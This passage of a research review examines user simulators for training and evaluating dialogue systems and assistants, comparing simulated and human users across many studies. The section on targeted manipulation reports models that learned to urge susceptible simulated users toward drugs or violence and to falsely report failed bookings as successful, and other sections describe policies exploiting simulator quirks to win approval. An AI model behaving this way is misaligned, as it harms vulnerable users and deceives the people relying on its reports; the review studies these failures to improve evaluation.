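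The difference almost disappeared with people. Kreyssig and colleagues tested two policies trained on each simulator in 1,000 dialogues with paid online workers, who judged whether each dialogue had succeeded. The neural-trained policies succeeded in 91.8% and 93.4% of dialogues, and the agenda-trained ones in 90.0% and 88.5%. Testing on the neural simulator had exaggerated the difference. The best agenda-trained policy scored 71.5% there and the best neural-trained policy 98.0%, but they were less than two points apart with people.

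The study also found exploitation developing during training. Between 1,000 and 4,000 training dialogues, the policies trained on the neural simulator improved on that simulator, from 95.4% to 96.6%, and got worse on the agenda-based one, from 97.3% to 94.0%. This happened in all five training runs. For both simulators, the policy chosen for its score on the other simulator did better with people. With 250 dialogues per policy, these differences are small enough to be chance, but they are in the same direction.

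A simulator that produces more varied behaviour should be harder to exploit. Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*, built one by training two neural networks against each other. One generated user actions, the other classified actions as generated or real, and the first was rewarded when its actions were classified as real. The best of these adversarial simulators predicted recorded users less accurately than a conventionally trained network, but its behaviour varied more. Policies trained on it succeeded 8.3 percentage points more often, averaged over tests on all the simulators. The researchers then tested three sets of policies with people, in about 200 dialogues each.

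| Simulator used in training | Success with neural simulators | Success with agenda-based simulator | Success reported by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional neural | 76.4% | 72.7% | 86.6% |
| Adversarial neural | 77.2% | 88.7% | 88.2% |
| Agenda-based | 75.1% | 96.7% | 88.5% |

The three differed by 24 points with the agenda-based simulator and by 2 with people. Keizer and colleagues suggest that the simulator exaggerated the difference partly because it can get stuck in an endless loop when a conversation goes wrong. A more varied user would eventually say something else and end the loop.

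In both studies people decided whether a dialogue had succeeded, and people are generous judges, so the results don't show that they hardly notice a bad policy. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues asked callers to rate a policy trained on a simulator. The callers rated the dialogue a success in 94% of cases where the system had given them everything the task required, and in 68% of cases where it hadn't. At those rates, a 20-point difference in real success would appear as only about 5 points in the ratings.

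Gašić and colleagues mainly wanted to do without a simulator. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have needed around 100,000 dialogues, too many to collect from people. They used a faster method that tracks how uncertain each Q-value is and so takes fewer bad actions while learning. Their system started with random behaviour and learned from phone calls about restaurants and pubs. After each call, the caller pressed 1 if satisfied and 0 if not. After 680 calls, the system did about as well as the simulator-trained policy.

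The reward was still faulty when the system learned from live callers instead of a simulator. The researchers let the system keep learning until it had taken 2,960 calls, and after about 1,500 the callers' ratings began to diverge from actual task completion. They then retrained the policy from recorded calls and got a better one by leaving out calls where the rating contradicted the outcome, even though this discarded 590 of 1,952 dialogues. Another problem with learning from live users is that the first callers get a system that behaves almost at random.

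### Assistants trained on language-model users

Language models write far more natural replies than the early simulators did, but assistants can still learn habits that work only on the simulator. Suh and colleagues tested their trained assistants with 283 people, and also tested each assistant on simulators it had not trained with. They built all the simulators from the same language model. They simply instructed one to play a user, and trained another on users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models. They trained a third on later WildChat conversations and did not use it to train the assistants. Language-model graders scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

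| Simulator used in the test | Before training | Trained on role-playing simulator | Trained on first WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| First WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second WildChat simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only on the role-playing simulator would conclude that both kinds of training worked equally well. On the WildChat simulators, the two assistants score about 10 points apart, and the higher-scoring one is also the one people preferred. The assistant trained on the more realistic simulator also did well on the less realistic one, which repeats the converse result from 2005. Cross-model evaluation still overstated the benefit of the role-playing method, showing a gain of 12 points over the original assistant when people chose the two about equally often. This comparison is loose, because people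 compared replies on writing tasks side by side, while the graders scored whole conversations on many subjects.

When Suh and colleagues tested assistants on the first WildChat simulator, every assistant's scores fell in later turns, but the scores of one trained with a role-playing simulator fell faster. Its simulated users had always sent tidy, cooperative follow-up messages, so it had no practice with untidy or uncooperative ones. Using a larger language model for the role-playing simulator did not significantly improve the assistant, though a larger model did help when the simulator had learned from real messages.

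Even a simulator that learned from people can be exploited once the assistant's training leads to conversations unlike those the simulator learned from. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation from part of a real conversation and generating only a few turns. This limits how far errors can build up, but it also makes it harder for the assistant to learn behavior that helps only later in a conversation, such as asking a clarifying question. Developers can also retrain the simulator on new conversations between people and the updated assistant, but this brings back the expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

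*LOGIGEN* (2026), a project that generates training tasks for customer-service agents and similar systems, shows exploitation developing over a training run. It used one language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as the simulated user in two versions that differed only in temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choice is. The agent trained on the more predictable, low-temperature version earned higher rewards sooner. But when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, while its score with the original simulator stayed high throughout. The agent trained on the more random version earned less during training but held steady with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other.

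The reward in this experiment depended only on whether the agent had made the right changes to a database, so flattering the simulated user earned nothing. The researchers think the agent may instead have learned to phrase its messages in ways that drew extra hints or favourable replies from that particular model. An objective measure of success doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation, but exploitation is easier when the reward depends on the simulated user's approval. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators tend to agree with an assistant's mistakes, which lets it learn to win approval without completing the task.

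In the newest work, researchers build simulators that are deliberately difficult. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a simulator on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements step by step or refusing to clarify a request. They then trained one agent on it and another on GPT-5.5 playing the user, and tested both on nine simulators that neither had encountered. The first agent scored higher on all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. This cross-model evaluation is much broader than the one in 2005, which used three simulators. But five of the nine were general-purpose language models, which may well share faults, and Phan and colleagues have not shown that the first agent also does better with people.

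### Learning to manipulate a few users

In all these cases the system exploited something false about the simulator, but a system can also exploit a simulated weakness that some real people have. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. The models had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the situations. After a few rounds, they encouraged simulated therapy clients to take drugs or commit violence if the clients approved of such advice. They also learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

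It seems unrealistic for every user to reward harmful advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users who did. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when the susceptible users made up only 2%, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while still giving the others proper advice. This won approval from both groups, whereas encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the 98%. The effect persisted when the text no longer labelled the susceptible users as gullible.

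A test that samples users in the same proportions can easily miss this. If 2% of users are susceptible, a sample of 100 independent conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰), and one or two would barely move the average score. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language also missed it. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

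The countermeasures were unreliable. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the benchmark scores but had little effect on the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. In another attempt, a second language model removed harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then began talking users out of booking at all.

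The researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulator, and they did not test the trained models on people, partly for ethical reasons. The experiment therefore can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. It does show that a model can learn the behaviour from a small group of susceptible users, provided something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users.

### Testing on the training data

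Schatzmann and colleagues objected that evaluating a policy on the simulator that trained it amounts to testing it on its training data. The objection applies equally to safety. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on simulated users in a manic episode, and the simulator makes every user mention their lithium by the second message. The assistant can earn full marks by giving a warning whenever the word "lithium" appears. It will also pass a test with a thousand new personas, because the same simulator generates their messages and makes them mention lithium too. But it would give a real user who never mentions his medication a writing schedule that starts at 4 a.m., with no warning.

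The developer also cannot count on real users to correct the assistant's mistakes. Someone who wants a restaurant will notice a wrong answer and ask again, which may be one reason weak policies did better with people than with simulators. But a man who enjoys being told how well he sounds has no such reason to correct the assistant.

The problem is smaller if the developer uses the simulator only for testing. For any policy π, one can write

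result with simulated users = result with real users + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Training on the simulator looks for the policy with the highest total, and so tends to find one with a large, flattering error. If the assistant learned from other data, nothing in its training favoured a large e(π). The error is still there, but it may make the assistant look either better or worse than it is.

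Even without training on the simulator, developers can bring the bias back by choosing between versions by their test results. For example, suppose ten versions of an assistant all fail 10% of real users, and the simulator's error for each version is independent, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The version that looks safest will show a failure rate of about 5.4% on average, although it is no safer than the rest. Fixing each failure and running the same test again has a similar effect.

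A separate simulator for the final test helps only if it has different faults. If the assistant was trained with a role-playing language model, a second one may be just as cooperative. Similarly, all three simulators in 2005 answered four questions at once. The second WildChat simulator was a better choice because it had learned from different conversations with different assistants. The final test also needs different graders, because an assistant can learn the biases of those used in training. Suh and colleagues used one set of language models to grade during training and another for their benchmark of real tasks.

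## How language-model users differ from people on the same tasks

To measure the simulator gap directly, researchers have to give people and simulators the same tasks and the same assistant. Two research groups did this in 2026, both using τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants in which a language model plays the customer.

### How a language model plays a customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, each with a hidden instruction for the simulator. In one task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the assistant can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

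As in Suh and colleagues' set-up, the simulator, originally GPT-4, writes the customer's messages until it outputs a stop marker. The simulator can't see how the assistant looks up and changes orders. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer test of assistants for bookings and similar services, works in much the same way.

A simple program scores the assistant:

reward = r_action × r_output

Both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should, and the second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain the required facts. For Mei Davis, the assistant must return the water bottle, change nothing else, and mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The assistant can still score 1 if it breaks a rule, such as by making the return without asking her to confirm it.

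This scoring works only if each task has one correct outcome, so the instruction has to settle every choice the customer might face. Yao and colleagues tried each draft with an assistant, read the conversation and rewrote the instruction until they found no ambiguity. Simulated customers therefore have more precise wishes than many real customers. The simulators also sometimes reasoned badly. One accepted the assistant's lamp recommendation without checking the lamp's features, though the researchers point out that real customers do this too.

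Results vary from run to run even when the instruction stays the same. GPT-4o, the best assistant in the original study, succeeded in 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%. The researchers set the simulator, but not the assistant, to vary its wording, so much of this variation probably began with small changes in what the simulated customer wrote.

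### What the simulated customers wrote

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online, who read the same instructions and played the same roles. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

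In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, began with "Sure!", gave both details in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, and the person took eight. The averages show the same contrast:

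| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also complained more harshly than simulators. Simulators tended to redirect the conversation politely, while one person wrote "This is ridiculous" and asked why the assistant couldn't just waive the fees. When the assistant opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the human customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. In a similar mix-up, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the assistant to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip. Zhou and colleagues counted complaints by matching words across all messages, so their figures don't measure how customers respond to a particular mistake.

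Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a similar difference in politeness when GPT-4o played the customer in the shop tasks. It used polite phrases in 39.2% of its messages, against 19.9% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. But its messages were hardly longer than people's. Wordiness seems to depend more on the task and the prompt than politeness does.

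In both studies the people were acting too, and may have complained or given up less readily than real customers. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting from 1,000 conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes. These covered 16 domains, including cybersecurity, nutrition, job applications and songwriting. The researchers summarised the task in each conversation and had seven simulators attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

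The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on prompting wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators praised the assistant far more, expressed joy more often, and revealed more about their supposed relationships, past and plans. Their requests also differed. In conversations about job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit text, while GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, asked for advice on improving a CV.

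Some of the extra praise may have been deserved, because the real users had talked to older assistants. But a better assistant does little to explain why a simulator would write 14 times as much as a person.

### Simulators that leak and invent information

A simulator that volunteers information may be breaking its own instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested this in *UserProxyBench* with 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering a phone company, an airline, a shop and a bank. The assistant was always GPT-5.5, and seven language models each played the customer. Their instructions were to give each piece of information only when the assistant asked for it. A language model wrote about six pass-or-fail criteria for each task and later graded the customer's side of each conversation against them.

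The simulator broke at least one criterion in 24.4% of the conversations in which the assistant succeeded. The most common fault was giving information too early. One simulated phone customer gave a name and phone number in the first message, before the assistant had asked for either. Other simulated customers invented events. One said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool for doing so, and the phone stayed in airplane mode. Another reported that a picture message had gone through, although the last check had shown a failure.

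The simulator's early disclosures lowered the assistant's success rate by only about four percentage points on average, so the score alone would not have revealed them. But they changed what the test measured, because the assistant had less to find out. In successful conversations, it asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call when the simulator had disclosed too much.

Jain and Sandhu measured how well the simulator followed its instructions, which is different from how realistically it behaved. A real caller may well open with a name and number, or claim to have restarted a router they never touched. Their grader was also lenient. The simulator failed to take a required action in 54 of the phone company conversations, and 23 of these still passed every criterion.

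### Too easy on some tasks and too hard on others

GPT-5.2 succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers in Zhou and colleagues' study, by τ-bench's own scoring. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played customers, and reached 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the assistant in "easy mode". The simulated customers give details early, tolerate mistakes and rarely get annoyed, so the assistant avoids much of what makes customer service difficult.

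Seshadri and colleagues got a more complicated result by looking at easy and hard tasks separately. They first ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, and sorted the tasks into six levels by the number of successes, from none to five. They picked three tasks at each level. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted four tasks each, with GPT-4o still as the assistant. To compare the results, the researchers used an expected calibration error (ECE), which is the weighted average difference between the two success rates:

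ECE = Σ wᵢ × |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the success rate at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. An ECE of 0 would mean that success rates were the same with simulated and human customers at every level.

The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States and 50.0% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated figure was 50.0% because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty level. The ECE was 15.1 points, much larger than the difference of about five points between the averages, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled in the averages. On the hardest tasks, where the assistant had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with 60% of simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.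 Among White participants who spoke Standard American English, the errors cancelled almost completely, giving an overall success rate of 50.6%, but the ECE was still 11.7 points.

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A success rate can't be lower than 0%, so any error at the hardest level must be an underestimate. Luck also contributes, since a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). As a rough correction, if every true rate was equally likely beforehand, a task with no successes in five runs has an expected rate of 14%, and one with three successes has an expected rate of 57%. The human results of 30.8% and 39.0% are still far from these figures, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

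Simulated customers differ from people in more than how easy they are to help. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure. With simulated customers, the assistant alone was responsible in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40.0%. With people, the assistant was responsible in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. People misunderstood the task or did only part of it more often than simulators did, which would make moderately difficult tasks harder with people.

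The study doesn't explain why people succeeded at tasks that simulators never completed. One possibility is that a single language model with a fixed instruction approaches a task in much the same way every time, so if that approach leads the assistant into a mistake, every run fails. People try a wider range of approaches, some of which may avoid the mistake.

An assistant's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model playing the customer, GPT-4o's success rate on the full set of shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. In Jain and Sandhu's study, the range was 15 points. If a developer tested two similar assistants with different simulators, differences of this size could easily change which one looks better.

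### A better stand-in for some people than for others

The simulator's errors were larger for some groups. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's ECE was 11.7 for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers. A developer who relied on the simulated success rate of 50% would not have seen these gaps.

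It is unclear why the assistant's success rate differed between speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and speakers of Standard American English (SAE). The two groups' messages were similar in average length and politeness. The assistant took the right kind of action but got the details wrong in 39.0% of tasks for AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for SAE speakers. The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, all the AAVE speakers were Black and all the SAE speakers were White, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Results for the oldest group of AAVE speakers are less certain because it had only 22 members.

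Among people aged 18 to 34, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 18.9 for participants in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Success rates in these countries did not differ significantly.

These ECEs are probably somewhat too high. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so random errors add up instead of cancelling, and these errors are larger in small groups. Zhou and colleagues' groups of participants had an ECE of about 8 points when compared with each other, so even a simulator that behaved exactly like people would score above 0.

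### Simulated users as raters

Some tests also use the simulator to rate the assistant afterwards. Zhou and colleagues had participants fill in a survey after each conversation, and had language models answer the same questions about the same conversations. The models were too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's resemblance to a human representative higher than the participants did, by 55% of the scale's length. It also overestimated their willingness to use the assistant again, but was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded.

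τ-bench's automatic score disagreed with the participants too. They judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. Neither side is always right. The program accepts only one outcome, and the tasks contain some known errors. But a customer can also leave satisfied without noticing that the assistant changed the wrong order.

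Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, suggest that simulating users is difficult partly because it's hard to judge a conversation from outside. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with an AI assistant and then report how they had felt at each turn. A language model that read the conversations inferred the shoppers' satisfaction poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.17, and people who read them did no better, at 0.16. The model and the human readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.58. Much of what users feel evidently never appears in their messages, so a simulator can't learn it from transcripts alone.

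### One index for resemblance

Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into a User-Sim Index. For each feature of the customer's messages, they compared the simulator's average M with the human average H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o scores 48 for polite phrases (15.3% for people, 49.0% for GPT-4o) and only 7 for short messages (29.0% and 1.0%). The researchers averaged such scores within four areas: communication style (D1), how much information the customer gives and when (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to problems (D4). The index adds the ECE, here a fraction between 0 and 1, and a score called Eval, which measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's:

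USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

When the researchers compared their groups of participants with each other, people scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It did worst on communication style, scoring 45.1 compared with 87.4 for people. Outside the GPT family, more capable models did not reliably score higher. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the small, older GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of the 31 tested, but these results give little reason to assume they imitate customers better.

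The index is a poor guide to whether a simulator predicts the assistant's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as between people, yet its index was only 60.3. GPT-3.5-turbo had by far the worst ECE, 0.339, but a slightly higher index of 62.1, because the ECE counts for only a sixth of the total. Bernard and Balog found the same mismatch with simpler simulators. The four behavioural scores also compare only averages, so they can miss a lack of variety.

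### Better prompts and trained users

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the simulator's behavior with a new prompt, which they tested with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. It told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration. The simulator did worse overall, with the index falling from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE rising from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a small test of one prompt, so a better prompt might still work.

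Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite phrases only once or twice per conversation. The expected calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a name and home city from a particular country brought it 7.9 points closer to Indian participants but moved it 8.6 points further from Kenyan ones. Liu and colleagues found that three language models disclosed personal information even less realistically when given a persona written to suit the task than when simply told to act as a human user. If instructions have such mixed effects on simulations of ordinary shoppers and chatbot users, personas of vulnerable users need at least as much checking.

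Simulated users behave more like people when they are given detailed profiles of real people. *SimulatorArena* extracted a profile from each recorded conversation, including the person's message length, how they gave feedback and what they already knew. In mathematics tutoring, people wrote about 16 words per message, compared with about 90 for a simulator without a profile and 24 for one with a profile. With profiles, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. This method requires real conversations about similar tasks, which a developer may not have for a new product.

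Another option is to train a language model on users' messages, as Suh and colleagues did. UserLM, a small model trained this way, was the closest to real users on most of Liu and colleagues' measures. Its feedback to the assistant differed from real users' about a quarter as much as the next-best simulator's did. It wrote 90 words per conversation, closer than any other simulator to the real average of 150. But its vocabulary was much narrower than people's, and it was worse than some prompted models at deciding when to stop. The results also somewhat overstate its similarity to real users, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because its training data came from WildChat, as did some of the test conversations.

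The same model did badly in τ-bench, with an index of 62.0, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Three other models trained for role-playing or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The assistant succeeded less often with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models couldn't follow the detailed instructions, rather than because they were more demanding customers. That seems right, and it fits the results from Liu and colleagues. Besides sounding natural, as it must when chatting about a topic, a user in τ-bench has to carry out a complicated errand accurately.

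Training works better when the recordings match the test. In *ConvApparel*, about a fifth of the shopping conversations used a deliberately unhelpful assistant. Meshi, Balog and colleagues trained one simulator only on conversations with the helpful assistant, and gave another simulator similar real conversations from the same set as examples. Both were then tested with the unhelpful assistant, which was new to them. They expressed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. A simulator with only a prompt remained unnaturally polite and patient, according to Meshi and Goldman (2026), in an article also titled *ConvApparel*. The other two simulators' ability to adapt to an unfamiliar assistant is encouraging, though the study tested only one kind of bad assistant.

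Even these simulators were easy to detect. A classifier trained to tell real shoppers from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and a much simpler one that used only words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. A third classifier, trained only on the prompted simulator's conversations, flagged just 4% of the trained simulator's conversations as simulated, so training the simulator had removed the more obvious signs.

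It is unclear how much the differences a classifier detects between simulated users and people matter, because it can pick up habits of punctuation or vocabulary that have no effect on the assistant. In *SimulatorArena*, copying people's writing style alone did little to bring simulated ratings closer to human ones. For tutoring, the most useful part of the user profile was how the person interacted, for example by asking for clarification. Judgments of realism can also conflict. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with the users in 795 real conversations. Some simulators that language-model judges rated as very realistic still didn't match people's range of vocabulary, and the ranking of similar simulators could change with the judge.

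### Getting the ranking right and getting the level right

The evidence most favourable to simulated users comes from ranking assistants. *SimulatorArena* used a language model to rate assistants from their tutoring conversations. Its ratings of conversations with real students had a correlation of 0.83 with the students' own ratings. Replacing the students with the profile-based simulator lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.77. These correlations come from 27 averages, one for each of nine assistants at three levels of difficulty, and the assistants varied widely in quality.

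That study can't show whether simulators get the overall level of the scores right. The researchers adjusted for how generous each participant was, which removes most of the information about the level, and a rank correlation ignores the rest. The two human studies of τ-bench show that simulators get the level wrong, but each paired people with only one assistant, so neither tested whether simulators rank assistants correctly.

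The ranking can also be wrong if the simulator's error differs between assistants, which could happen because simulated and real customers disclose details differently. Suppose assistant A succeeds with 70% of customers who give all the details at once and 65% of those who give them bit by bit. Assistant B succeeds with 80% and 50%. If 90% of simulated customers give everything at once, B looks better, by 77% to 69.5%. If only 40% of real customers do so, A is better, by 67% to 62%, because the simulation included too few of the customers A handles better than B. A wrong ranking is less likely when one assistant is better with both kinds of customer.

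Correcting the level of simulated scores requires some results from people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. The range of difficulty matters because the simulator's error can vary with it. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the simulated average was about five points too high for participants in the United States, but subtracting five points from every estimate would make the one for the hardest tasks less accurate. The right correction may also differ between groups of users.

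Checking simulated users against people is affordable for ordinary tasks. In *SimulatorArena*, a tutoring conversation with a person cost $5.33, so 500 of them would cost about $2,700. A conversation with a profile-based simulator cost $0.09.

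## Making a simulator play a particular kind of user

People in a manic episode rarely appear in a random sample of conversations, so a tester who wants to know how an assistant treats them has to make the simulator play one. The tester can describe the user in a prompt, train the simulator on recorded conversations labeled with traits such as "easily frustrated", or give it an explicit model of the user's state of mind. All three methods can produce convincing messages, but some safety tests also need the simulated user to get better or worse depending on what the assistant does, which is harder to achieve.

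### Describing the user in a prompt

A persona prompt is the easiest method and needs no recordings of the people it describes. But simulators tend to follow the description more closely than real people would. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, had a language model read WildChat conversations and describe each user's traits, such as how well they understood computer systems. They prompted a simulator with these profiles, and a language model scored how well the resulting messages fitted them. The simulator scored 0.90, while the real users, measured against their own profiles, scored 0.72. The simulator's scores also varied less, with an entropy of 0.64 compared with 1.10 for people, where 0 means every score is the same. A simulator playing someone who is bad with computers can therefore become a stereotype, when a real person like that would still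 get some things right.

Simulated people in distress are often too easy to help. Counsellors who practised on the simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) said that most of the patients seemed motivated and ready to change. Experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) found a simulated distressed client too agreeable and its grammar too polished.

Telling the model to resist help creates a different problem, because the resistance can be unrealistic. One participant in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) said that the simulated patient refused every suggestion "in the nicest way possible", and that most real people just lie. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatientAct* that a client with a fixed "resistant" style resists an empathic therapist as much as a dismissive one.

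Safety training may be one cause, because it teaches models to be helpful and honest. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play 800 fictional characters and used a language model to score how faithful each performance was. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.62 for villains. The models did worst with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, but they infer it from which traits and models scored badly, and the cause may instead be that subtle deceit is harder to write. If simulated users share this weakness, they would be less faithful when playing a persona who hides his illness or lies about taking his tablets.

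Patients played by language models still express distress. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared them with patients played by people. Among the human performers, 69.3% of replies were emotionally neutral. The models' share was 18.3 percentage points lower, and they expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. This is compatible with the counsellors' complaints, because a simulated patient can express misery in every message and still accept the first piece of advice, while a real patient may do neither.

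A persona can also fade during a long conversation. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small model reflect on 720 conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant. They took the average difference in its internal activity between the two roles as the "user" direction. In conversations of 20 to 40 messages, activity in that direction weakened over time.

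Jeong and colleagues strengthened the role by adding this difference back into the model's activity while it wrote. This made messages shorter and more casual, but it exaggerated the behaviour. Simulated mathematics students expressed doubt in 57.2% of messages, up from 39.4%, while real students did so in 33.7%. Strong steering also made the students' individual profiles harder to recognise.

### Labels taken from finished conversations

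Before training a simulator on recorded conversations, a developer can have an annotator, often a language model, read each conversation to the end and give it a label, such as "easily frustrated". The developer then trains the simulator to write each of the user's messages from the label and the conversation so far. To test a new assistant, the tester gives the simulator a label and runs a conversation between it and the assistant.

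The label partly describes the old assistant. Some users may have become frustrated only because its answers were useless. The simulator learns to sound frustrated whenever it receives the label, even if the new assistant's answers are perfect. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the label carries information about the end of the conversation into earlier turns.

In one example, an assistant recommends one of two items, and the user either buys it or leaves. Users buy item 1 in 80% of the cases where it is recommended, and item 0 in 20%. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). The developer labels each recording "buys" or "leaves", trains the simulator on the labeled recordings, and then gives it each label half the time, as in the recordings.

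The new assistant always recommends item 1, so its true success rate is 0.8. In the simulation, its success rate is still 0.5, because users labelled "buys" buy and users labelled "leaves" leave, whatever the assistant recommends. An assistant that always recommended item 0 would also score 0.5, although its true success rate would be only 0.2.

Tennenholtz and colleagues derive the size of the error for any conversation. For a given label, the simulated probability of the conversation divided by its true probability is the product, over all turns, of

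P(label | conversation before the assistant's message) / P(label | conversation including that message)

Both probabilities come from the old assistant's recordings, and the full formula averages the product over the labels an annotator might give. In the example, the probability of the label "buys" is 0.5 before the recommendation and 0.8 after the assistant recommends item 1. The bias factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the simulation produces purchases 0.625 times as often as it should. It produces failed sales 2.5 times as often as it should (0.5/0.2). The factor is always 1 only if the label doesn't depend on the assistant's messages.

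A second result is about how the error builds up over a conversation. Suppose half of users make request A and half make request B. The old assistant satisfied all the A users and half the B users, so a simulator told to play satisfied users opens with A two thirds of the time. The new assistant is stricter and satisfies only 50% of A users and 10% of B users. Five sixths of its satisfied users ask for A, so the simulator opens with A too rarely.

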